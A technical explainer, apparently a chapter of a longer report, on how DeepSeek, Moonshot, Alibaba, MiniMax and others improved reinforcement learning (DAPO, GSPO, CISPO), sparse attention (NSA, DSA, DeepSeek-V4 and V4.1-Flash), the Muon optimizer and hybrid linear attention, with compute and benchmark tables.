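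Neither version correctly estimates the advantage of answers to hard questions. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that only groups with both right and wrong answers contribute to training. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight must contain at least one correct answer to contribute, so its success rate is at least 12.5%. Correct answers therefore look less exceptional than they are, with a GRPO advantage of at most 2.65 instead of the 4.36 that the true success rate would give.

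### Discarding groups that teach nothing

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. The team then added five changes one after another.

| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
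| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize answers close to the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The last change keeps generating answers until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. It brought the largest gain, although the order of the changes may affect how much each appears to contribute. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about the computation needed to generate the extra answers. The ByteDance team argues in *DAPO* that the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes, so some additional ones need not slow it down much. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but the step count does not measure the computation used for discarded answers.

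The team kept answers varied by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the original setting, ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. Rare tokens that might begin a new line of reasoning therefore gain little. DeepSeek used a far looser setting, ε = 10, in R1's first stage, and reported in its expanded account of R1 that low values made the model worse. This difference in settings may explain part of the gap between 30% and 47%.

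DAPO and Dr. GRPO both omit the penalty for drift, so training needs no reference model. This saves another 2 of GRPO's 10 FLOP per token per active weight.

### Instability in mixture-of-experts models

GRPO can become unstable in mixture-of-experts models because each update also changes which experts the router picks. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an Alibaba model with 30 billion weights, about 10% of the experts that processed the same answer were different after a single update. The probabilities of individual tokens, and the ratios GRPO computes from them, then fluctuated widely. Some runs collapsed, and restarting from an earlier saved state did not rescue them.

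Alibaba's Qwen team first dealt with this by recording which experts had processed each token and using the same ones again during the update. This worked, but took extra memory and communication. Its later method, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s_i = (probability of answer *i* now / its probability when generated)^(1/|o_i|)

The ratio s_i is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 10,000-token answer becomes three times as likely, its ratio is 3, but s_i rises by only about 0.01%. GSPO clips whole answers, with limits on s_i of 0.03% below 1 and 0.04% above it. In the Qwen team's experiment, GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still improved the model more with the same compute.

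Clipping may matter more to GSPO than the whole-answer ratio that Zheng and colleagues credit. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on a model of the same type in which GSPO did about equally well without weighting updates by this ratio, as long as the clipping stayed.

GSPO could also save some compute. The program that generates answers and the one that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answer, so labs usually recompute them with the training program before an update. Zheng and colleagues expect that GSPO can skip this step because it uses the probability of the whole answer, which is less sensitive to small errors in single tokens.

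MiniMax developed CISPO in 2025 for its mixture-of-experts model M1. GRPO drops a token from the update when it passes the clipping limit, whereas CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps it. Rare words that mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning, such as "however" or "wait", therefore still contribute.

### Reinforcement learning in 2026

DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4, but now to train separate specialists rather than one model on everything. *DeepSeek-V4* describes specialists for areas such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks and following instructions, each trained first on examples from its area and then with GRPO. DeepSeek then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. The model gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for the whole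 answer, but the model still has to generate the answers.

Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and other researchers have adopted it. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of models that learn a series of agent tasks, uses it at every stage of training.

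## Sparse attention: from NSA to DeepSeek-V4

R1 learned through reinforcement learning to write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, and attention takes more compute with every earlier token. DeepSeek reduced this compute with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selected part of the earlier text. It published a first design in February 2025, put a simpler one into DeepSeek-V3.2 later that year, and combined selection with compression in DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026.

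### Why long texts cost so much

Ordinary, or "dense", attention compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, so for a text of *n* tokens each head in each layer makes

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

comparisons, or about n²/2. A text of 131,072 tokens, which labs call 128K, takes about 8.6 billion comparisons. MLA stores less for each token but does not change this number.

In DeepSeek-V3, the model's weights account for about 74 billion FLOP per generated token, however long the text is. The model's dimensions imply that attention adds about 17 million FLOP for every earlier token, so beyond about 4,400 tokens it requires more computation than the rest of the model. At 128K tokens, it takes 2.2 trillion FLOP, 30 times as much as the rest. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2025) estimates that attention takes 70 to 80% of the time needed to generate a token after 64,000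 tokens of text.

Reasoning models and agents regularly work with texts of this length. An agent works in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and every file it opens and every result it gets back lengthens the text. When DeepSeek tested V4 on programming tasks, it allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens. Training such models with reinforcement learning also requires generating these long texts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the inefficiency of dense attention as an obstacle to both using and post-training open models.

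### Sparsity added after training

In a long text, most tokens receive very little attention, so a model should be able to skip them without losing much. Researchers had developed many ways to make an already trained model skip tokens. Yuan and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, including its founder Liang Wenfeng, found that these methods made models worse and often saved less time than expected.

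Three sparse attention methods were tested on a model with 27 billion weights that had been trained with full attention. Each token could attend to 2,560 others. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, the methods scored 30.3, 38.3 and 39.2, compared with 43.7 for full attention. A fourth method computed full attention first and then kept only the tokens with the highest scores. This saves no time, but it shows how well a perfect choice of tokens would work, and it scored 42.3. Ignoring the rest of the text therefore lowered the score by only 1.4 points, and most of the loss in the other three methods came from choosing the wrong tokens.

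The time savings are disappointing for several reasons. Some methods skip tokens only while the model generates text and still need full attention to read the prompt, so they hardly speed up summarizing a book. Others select tokens separately for each head, which works badly when heads share keys and values, as in grouped-query attention. If 16 heads share keys and a different sixteenth of the text is selected for each, the chip still has to read all of it. Chips also read long, continuous stretches of memory much faster than scattered pieces.

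Several methods cannot reduce the compute needed for training because they choose tokens by clustering or similar steps. These choices change abruptly rather than gradually, so training cannot adjust the weights through them.

### Native Sparse Attention

Yuan and colleagues proposed Native Sparse Attention (NSA), which is sparse from the start of training. Each layer has three attention branches, which cover the text at different levels of detail.

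| Branch | What each token attends to | Entries read at 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A summary of 32 tokens, with a new summary starting every 16 tokens | 4,096 |
| Selection | The 16 most relevant blocks of 64 tokens, in full | 1,024 |
| Sliding window | The latest 512 tokens | 512 |

A small network condenses each stretch of 32 tokens into one key and one value. The current token attends to all these summaries, and its attention weights also indicate which parts of the text matter. For each block of 64 tokens, the software adds up the weights of the summaries that overlap with it. It then keeps 16 blocks, consisting of the first block of the text, the two latest, and the 13 others with the highest totals. If a question concerns one clause of a long contract, the summary of that passage gets a high weight, and the selection branch can then attend to its original tokens.

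The layer adds up the results of the three branches:

output(t) = g_c(t) · A_c(t) + g_s(t) · A_s(t) + g_w(t) · A_w(t)

A_c, A_s and A_w are the outputs of the compression, selection and window branches. The gates g_c, g_s and g_w are numbers between 0 and 1 that another small network computes from the token's vector. The window has its own branch because patterns among nearby words are the easiest to learn, and without it the other two branches would mostly learn those patterns.

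Training cannot adjust the choice of blocks directly, but the weights that determine the choice also produce the compression branch's output, so the model learns good weights by learning to predict text.

The design suits the chip because the selected tokens come in continuous blocks and all heads that share keys and values use the same blocks. The test model has 16 heads in each of these groups. The chip loads a group's 16 queries for one token together, reads each selected block once and uses it for all 16. Standard attention programs instead load the queries of neighbouring tokens together, which would be inefficient here because those tokens may use different blocks.

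### How well NSA worked

Yuan and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with NSA and one with full attention. Each had 27 billion weights, of which 3 billion were active. They trained both models on 270 billion tokens in texts of about 8,000 tokens, and then on texts of 32,000 tokens. For the AIME test, they also trained both on 10 billion tokens of mathematical reasoning generated by R1.

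| | Full attention | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Nine general tests, average | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| LongBench, average | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| AIME 2024, up to 8,192 tokens per answer | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024, up to 16,384 tokens per answer | 9.2 | 14.6 |

NSA did better than full attention on seven of the nine general tests and seven of the ten LongBench tasks. This is surprising, because NSA attends to less of the text. Yuan and colleagues suggest that sparse attention filters out noise, but many of the general tests use short texts, in which NSA skips little or nothing. NSA also has separate keys and values for each branch, which gives the model more weights and may explain part of the gain. The AIME result is based on only 30 questions, most of which both models got wrong. The experiment is fairly good evidence that NSA does not hurt performance at this model size, but weaker evidence that it improves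 performance.

On A100 chips with 64,000-token texts, NSA's attention ran 9 times as fast as full attention in the forward pass and 6 times as fast in the backward pass. For text generation, Yuan and colleagues calculated an expected 11.6-fold speedup from the number of entries the chip has to read. All three figures cover attention alone, so the whole model would speed up less.

The computation NSA needs still grows with the square of the text's length, though much more slowly than in full attention, because there is one summary for every 16 tokens. At a million tokens, each new token would attend to about 65,000 summaries.

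### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with a different design, in September 2025, and V3.2 with the same architecture in December. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) has neither summaries nor gates. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token, and the layer attends to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For the current token *t* and an earlier token *s*, the score is

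I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j(t) · ReLU(q_j(t) · k(s))

Each indexer head *j* has its own query q_j and weight w_j, both computed from the current token. The earlier token has a single short key k(s), which all the heads share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two heads have query-key products of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5. The indexer takes little compute because it has few heads, needs no exponentials or value vectors, and can work with 8-bit numbers.

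With a 128K context, the main attention reads 2,048 of 131,072 tokens, or 1 in 64. But the indexer still has to score every token, so the total saving is smaller. If V3.2's indexer is the same size as V4's, with 64 heads of 128 numbers each, it does almost four times as much arithmetic as the main attention. The two together would then need about a thirteenth of the arithmetic of dense attention. The chip also has to read an indexer key for every earlier token, so memory reads fall only about eightfold.

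DSA does not shrink the KV cache, because a later token might select any earlier one. The indexer's keys make the cache about 11% larger, if they take one byte per number and the rest of the cache takes two.

This balance of savings would suit the H20, whose low arithmetic speed slows down dense MLA. A thirteenfold cut in arithmetic would help the H20 more than the H800. This fits the idea that DeepSeek developed methods to save whatever the export controls had made scarce. However, DeepSeek measured V3.2's running costs on H800s, and long texts are expensive to process on every chip.

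### Adapting a finished model

To make V3.2, DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, a V3-series model with dense attention that could handle 128K tokens, and added the indexer in two stages.

| | Dense warm-up | Sparse training |
|---|---|---|
| What DeepSeek trained | The indexer only | The indexer and the model |
| Attention | To all tokens | To 2,048 selected tokens |
| Steps | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Texts of 128K tokens per step | 16 | 480 |
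| Total tokens | 2.1 billion | 943.7 billion |

In the warm-up, the indexer learned to match the model's existing attention. For each token, the target was the attention weights summed across all heads and scaled to sum to one. Training brought the indexer's scores, after a softmax, as close as possible to this target. In the second stage, the model learned to predict text while attending only to the selected tokens, and the indexer kept learning to match the attention weights among them.

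The sparse stage used about 6% as many tokens as V3's original pre-training, so adapting the model took far less compute than retraining it from scratch, though still a nontrivial amount.

This probably explains why DeepSeek dropped most of NSA. NSA would have added summaries, gates and separate keys for each branch to a finished model, while DSA leaves the model's MLA layers as they are and only limits which tokens they use. DSA also selects single tokens rather than blocks of 64. Reading scattered tokens is less of a problem with MLA because each read serves all 128 heads, compared with 16 in NSA's test model.

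DeepSeek had tried something similar to the indexer while developing NSA. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate component in a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate attention weights and select blocks, but the model predicted text less well than NSA or full attention. The indexer's later success suggests that details such as selecting blocks or training the component from scratch caused the problem, rather than the idea of imitation.

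### Did V3.2 lose quality?

DeepSeek found no substantial drop in quality from V3.1-Terminus to V3.2-Exp on either short or long tasks. The two models went through the same post-training, and in November 2025 they had almost the same rating on ChatbotArena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In outside evaluations, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and also did better on Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories.

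But V3.2-Exp had also trained on more than 900 billion additional tokens, which could have hidden a small loss from sparsity. Z.ai's tests with GLM-5 are more convincing. According to *GLM-5*, Z.ai adapted the model to DSA with only 20 billion tokens, 2% of what DeepSeek used, and its long-context scores stayed close to the dense version's. When Z.ai then fine-tuned both versions on the same data, they tied in training loss and on benchmarks.

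These results weaken the case for training with sparse attention from the start. A finished dense model can switch to it with little or no loss if it has a trained indexer and some time to adapt. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' own experiment, in which choosing tokens perfectly caused little loss even without adaptation.

DeepSeek says it cut its API prices by more than 50% when it released V3.2-Exp (DeepSeek, 2026).

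### Compressing before selecting in V4

DSA's indexer becomes the largest user of compute when texts get very long. DeepSeek-V4, which can process a million tokens, reduces the indexer's computation by compressing the text first. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. V4 also has a new kind of connection between layers.

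Most of V4's layers alternate between two kinds of attention. Compressed sparse attention (CSA) produces one entry of 512 numbers for every four tokens, and all heads use that entry as both key and value. Each entry is a weighted average over eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. The model learns how to weight the tokens separately for each of the 512 numbers. An indexer like V3.2's then scores the entries, and V4-Pro attends to the 1,024 with the highest scores.

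Heavily compressed attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens shrink to about 8,000 entries, few enough for the layer to attend to all of them without an indexer.

Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form. Otherwise, a token could not attend to its immediate neighbours, because it can only use compressed groups that are already complete.

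V4 thus brings back NSA's summaries and sliding window, which DSA had dropped. NSA ran all its branches in every layer and combined their outputs with gates, while V4 puts detailed selection and coarse summaries in different layers.

The table shows roughly how many FLOP each design needs to generate one token, calculated from the models' published dimensions. The calculation again assumes that V3.2's indexer is the same size as V4's.

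| Billion FLOP per generated token | V3.1 (dense) | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, at any length | 74 | 74 | 98 |
| Indexer, 128K tokens | 0 | 131 | 16 |
| Attention, 128K tokens | 2,227 | 35 | 18 |
| Total, 128K tokens | 2,301 | 240 | 133 |
| Indexer, 1M tokens | 0 | 1,048 | 129 |
| Attention, 1M tokens | 17,816 | 35 | 77 |
| Total, 1M tokens | 17,890 | 1,157 | 304 |

At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs about 26% of V3.2's FLOP by this count. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 27%, weighting operations by their precision. The whole reduction comes from the indexer, which scores a quarter as many entries and runs in only half the layers. V4-Pro's attention itself does more arithmetic than V3.2's at this length, because the HCA layers read all their entries.

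V4-Pro's KV cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's because each layer stores, on average, about one entry for every eight tokens, and most of the stored values use 8 bits instead of 16. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOP and 7% of its cache.

The comparison at a million tokens is partly theoretical, since DeepSeek built V3.2 for 128K. At 128K, V4-Pro needs about 55% of V3.2's FLOP. V3.2 had already achieved most of the large saving over dense attention.

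DeepSeek used sparse attention for most of V4's pre-training. V4-Flash started with dense attention for its first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro did so for longer. DeepSeek lengthened the training sequences from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. It switched to sparse attention at 64,000, after a short warm-up for the indexer.

### What V4 retains at a million tokens

DeepSeek tested V4-Pro on MRCR, in which a model has to find particular passages among similar ones in a very long conversation. Its accuracy was stable up to 128K tokens and declined beyond that. At a million tokens it scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On CorpusQA, which asks questions about large collections of documents, Claude again scored highest at 71.7, followed by V4-Pro at 62.0 and Gemini at 53.8.

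V4 can use very long texts, but these scores do not measure how much quality it loses to compression. The decline beyond 128K might come from compression or from a shortage of very long training texts, and there is no V4 with dense attention to compare it with. V4's base models also beat V3.2's on LongBench v2, a harder test with long documents, scoring 44.7 (Flash) and 51.5 (Pro) against 40.2. But they had trained on more than twice as much text as V3, so the improvement is weak evidence about their attention.

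### Sharing selections between layers

Other Chinese labs have adopted DSA and looked for ways to reduce the indexer's work. Neighbouring layers tend to select similar tokens, so they can share a selection. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 selects up to 2,048 tokens, like V3.2, but only 21 of its 78 layers compute a selection, and the other 57 reuse one from a nearby layer (*LongStraw*, 2026). Meituan, the delivery company that develops the LongCat models, also shares selections across layers in its own design, *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026).

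*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports how V3.2's scores change when fewer of its layers make their own selection. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information planted in a long text. Asterisks mark differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Share of layers with their own selection | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.2 | −2.7* | +0.8 |
| 1/4 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
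| 1/8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1/16 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −5.6* |
| 1/32 | −2.7* | −8.6* | −29.8* |

V3.2 apparently loses little with an eighth of its indexers, although its score on RULER drops with half of them, which doesn't fit this pattern. The uncertainty on LongBench v2 is about three to five points in either direction for most settings, so a moderate loss could go undetected. With indexers in only 1 layer in 32, the model does far worse. Distillation, a further round of training, reduced that loss on LongBench v2 from 29.8 points to 5.2.

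These tests compare V3.2 with a version of itself that uses less computation, not with a dense model. They still suggest that a sparse model can fail suddenly when a lab cuts computation too far, and that tests with easier texts may not reveal the failure. On the older LongBench, for example, the worst setting lost less than three points.

### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026. The model has 552 billion weights in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a simpler attention design that drops HCA and uses a revised form of CSA in all but the first two layers. Some layers compute their own compressed entries and select from them. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make a new selection, and the rest reuse both the entries and the selection.

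The model also has a two-step indexer in the upper half of its 40 layers. The first indexer scores the whole text and picks a pool of candidates, for example 2,048 blocks of eight entries, or 16,384 entries in total. Later indexers score only this pool and select 512 entries from it, so their work no longer grows with the length of the text. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation per generated token by only a quarter, with operations again weighted by their precision.

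Processing a prompt also takes less compute. The upper 20 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most of the prompt passes through only the lower half of the model. The model therefore uses 8 billion weights for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it generates. This suits agents, which usually process far more tokens than they generate.

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from scratch, on texts of 64,000 tokens and without a dense warm-up, which is closer to what Yuan and colleagues had proposed. DeepSeek reports that the base model roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and programming with a third of the weights. It also used more and better training data, so this result can't be attributed to the new attention design alone. DeepSeek was confident enough in the smaller model to start phasing out V4-Pro, and from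 14 September it sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a new Pro model was ready.

An agent sends its growing text back to the model at every step, so DeepSeek stores the KV cache between requests instead of recomputing it. V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth of the cache storage that V4-Flash needs, partly because it doesn't store the uncompressed window on disk. The software approximately reconstructs that window by processing the latest 128 tokens again, which DeepSeek says hardly affects quality.

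*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices are twice as high. An agent that takes 200 steps and sends 300,000 tokens of earlier text at each step sends 60 million tokens in total. At off-peak prices, those tokens would cost $9 if none were cached and $0.18 if all were.

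## What other Chinese labs developed

DeepSeek took one of V4's main changes from its rival Moonshot, which had adapted the Muon algorithm for large models. Muon replaced AdamW, the algorithm most labs use to adjust a model's weights. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have also tried to process long texts with fewer computing resources, using attention layers whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. Huawei has worked on training large models on its own chips.

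### How Muon adjusts the weights

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to decide how far to move that weight. It treats each weight separately. Muon works on whole matrices and keeps only one running average. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, it computes

M ← μ · M + G

O = orthogonalize(M)

W ← W − η · O

Here μ is usually 0.95, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

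Any matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. In M, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so updating the weights with M directly would mostly change them along those few. Orthogonalizing M keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides M by its overall size to get X, then repeats the following step five times:

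X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

The step consists of matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. It changes each singular value x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵. The table uses a matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 as an example.

| | Strong direction | Medium direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After dividing by the matrix's size | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
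| Step 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Step 2 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Step 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Step 4 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Step 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The strengths differed a hundredfold at the start and are almost the same after five steps.

### From a speed contest to Moonshot

Keller Jordan, an American researcher working independently, developed Muon in 2024 with six collaborators. They tested it in a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it raised sample efficiency by over 30%, so it needed at least 23% less data for the same result, and added less than 3% to the running time. According to varunneal, who has written about the contest, the record later fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes within a year, partly through refinements to Muon.

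Results from such small models often fail to carry over to large ones, and at first this one didn't fully carry over either. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, describe Moonshot's attempt. Muon's advantage shrank in longer runs of larger models because some weights kept growing. Moonshot fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It also corrected for a side effect of orthogonalizing, which gives larger matrices smaller changes per weight. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the update became

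W ← W − η · (0.2 · √max(A, B) · O + λW)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. The factor 0.2 makes the changes about as large as AdamW's, so a lab can keep the learning rate it has already tuned for AdamW.

Moonshot then trained dense models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights with both AdamW and Muon. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the FLOP. The test was fair because Moonshot had searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon. But in the fitted curves, AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as compute grows (an exponent of −0.054, compared with −0.052 for Muon). This would mean that Muon's advantage shrinks in larger models, though the difference in exponents is too small to rely on.

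Liu and colleagues also compared the two on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, after training on 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored higher on ten of eleven tests. The gap was large in programming (37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval) and negligible on MMLU (60.4 against 60.2).

The saving applies mainly to new models. When Moonshot fine-tuned Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5-7B model, Muon did no better than the usual algorithm.

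Muon needs each gradient matrix in one place, but labs normally spread the data for weight updates over many chips. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to the training software of the time, which happened to store matrices in a suitable way, and to the many small experts in Moonshot's models, which kept the matrices small. DeepSeek had introduced such fine-grained experts to save arithmetic, but they also made Muon easier to run.

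### Keeping Kimi K2 stable

Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2, released in July 2025. K2 has 1.04 trillion weights and is otherwise close to V3 in design.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights (billion) | 671 | 1,040 |
| Active weights (billion) | 37 | 32.6 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Training tokens (trillion) | 14.8 | 15.5 |

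By the rule of 6 FLOP per token and active weight, K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly less than V3.

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that when a test model with 53 billion weights was trained with Muon, its attention scores (the products of queries and keys) soon exceeded 1,000. Scores that large tend to make the loss jump or the run fail. A common remedy is to normalize every key, but that doesn't work with MLA, which never computes the full keys during generation.

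Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each update, the software looks up the highest score S that each head produced in the batch. If S is above 100, it calculates

γ = 100 / S

and multiplies the head's query and key weights by √γ each. A head that reached 400 has γ = 0.25, so both sets of weights halve and the score drops to 100. Only a few heads need this. MLA's position key is shared by all heads, so Moonshot leaves it alone and multiplies the matching query weights by the full γ.

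In K2's training, the highest scores hit the limit of 100 early and fell on their own after about 30% of the steps. The loss never spiked over the 15.5 trillion training tokens. However, QK-Clip does not prevent every kind of instability. *Musec* (2026) reports that Muon failed in small models at a very high learning rate, with or without QK-Clip.

K2 also shows how a lab can accept less efficient training to reduce the compute needed to run the model. Moonshot found that doubling the number of attention heads would lower the loss by 0.5 to 1.2%. Based on the curve Liu and colleagues fitted for Muon, achieving the same reduction without the extra heads would take very roughly 10 to 25% more training compute. Moonshot still chose 64 heads, because 128 would have raised the computation per generated token by 83% on texts of 128,000 tokens.

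Moonshot said it chose Muon because of a shortage of good text rather than of chips. Muon helps a model learn more from each token, so the model needs fewer tokens. For the same reason, Moonshot had another model rewrite some of K2's training texts. In a test, an early version of K2 scored 28.9% on a factual quiz after training once on each of ten rewritten versions of a text, compared with 23.8% after training on the original ten times.

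### Muon in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4's weights, citing faster learning and better stability. It kept AdamW for a few parts, such as the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two changes to Moonshot's method. DeepSeek runs ten Newton–Schulz steps instead of five, and the last two use different coefficients (2, −1.5 and 0.5), which bring the singular values almost exactly to 1. Moonshot had found no benefit from the extra precision, and DeepSeek published no comparison. V4 also doesn't need QK-Clip. Its new attention design stores one vector that serves directly as the key, so DeepSeek can normalize the keys. V4's loss still jumped during training, but DeepSeek traced the jumps to the expert layers.

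The best outside confirmation comes from *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which compares the algorithms on two mixture-of-experts models built on Nvidia's designs. One has 30 billion weights and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Muon did at least as well as AdamW and, unlike AdamW, kept improving with larger batches. Larger batches let a lab spread a training run over more chips, so this advantage matters most to labs with many chips.

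### Attention with a fixed-size state

Linear attention removes the growing KV cache from a layer. In ordinary attention, the exponential function turns each query-key product into a weight, so the model has to compare every new query with every stored key. Without the exponential, the sum can be rearranged:

output(t) = Σⱼ v(j) · (k(j) · q(t)) = (Σⱼ v(j) k(j)ᵀ) · q(t) = S(t) · q(t)

S(t) is a matrix that the model updates with each token:

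S(t) = S(t − 1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

The model can then discard the keys and values. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) notes that this makes the layer a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed amount of memory. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 entries per head, however long the text is.

A fixed amount of memory can't hold everything. If a program sets a variable to 3 and later to 5, both values enter S under nearly the same key, and looking up the variable returns a mixture. Most current designs therefore let old content fade. Many also use the delta rule, which looks up what S already holds under a key and removes it before writing the new value. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version, does both:

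S′ = S(t − 1) · Diag(α(t))

S(t) = S′ + β(t) · (v(t) − S′ · k(t)) · k(t)ᵀ

Each number in α(t) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of one column of S the model keeps. β(t) sets how completely the new value replaces the old one. The model computes both from the current token. In Gated DeltaNet, the design that KDA extends, α is a single number per head, so all columns of a head's S decay at the same rate.

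Even with these improvements, linear attention layers are poor at finding an exact detail far back in the text. Labs therefore build hybrid models, in which one of every few layers keeps full attention and its cache.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax was the first of these labs to build a very large hybrid. MiniMax-01, from January 2025, has 456 billion weights and 80 layers. Only ten layers use full attention, and the other 70 use lightning attention, a form of linear attention in which old content fades at a fixed rate. Lightning attention divides the text into blocks, compares tokens directly within a block and uses the state S for everything earlier, so the chip can process many tokens at once during training. In MiniMax's smaller experiments, models with only linear layers failed to retrieve details, while the hybrid did as well as full attention or better.

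In June 2025 MiniMax released MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model with the same design. The company calculated that M1 needed 25% of the FLOP that DeepSeek-R1 needed to generate 100,000 tokens. The design therefore looked well suited to a lab with few chips.

Four months later, MiniMax released MiniMax-M2, which used full attention in every layer. MiniMax explained that the hybrid had matched full attention on standard tests such as MMLU, BBH and LongBench, but that larger hybrid models were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts, a weakness it had not seen in smaller experiments. It also tried converting M2 to a hybrid with sliding windows, in which most layers see only recent tokens, but the results on long tasks were poor.

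The other reasons were practical. Linear attention needs less arithmetic, but memory speed often limits its programs, so they don't run proportionally faster. Rounding errors build up in the state, which makes the state harder to store in few bits. Software for reusing the cache between requests and for drafting several tokens ahead was also much less mature. Finally, linear attention is faster only above a certain length, which *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) puts at about 8,000 tokens.

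MiniMax's experience is a reason to be cautious about efficiency claims based on small models and standard tests. M1 did use fewer FLOP, but the company judged the saving wasn't worth the loss in quality.

### Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear

Alibaba and Moonshot reached the opposite conclusion at almost the same time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. The Qwen team found that this mixture did better than either kind of layer alone, and that Gated DeltaNet was better at learning from examples in the prompt than sliding windows or Mamba2, another design with a fixed-size state.

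Alibaba also reported that Qwen3-Next matched its dense 32-billion-weight model using 9.3% of the training compute. Linear attention can explain little of this saving, because Qwen3-Next has only 3 billion active weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Those two differences alone would reduce the arithmetic to about 4%.

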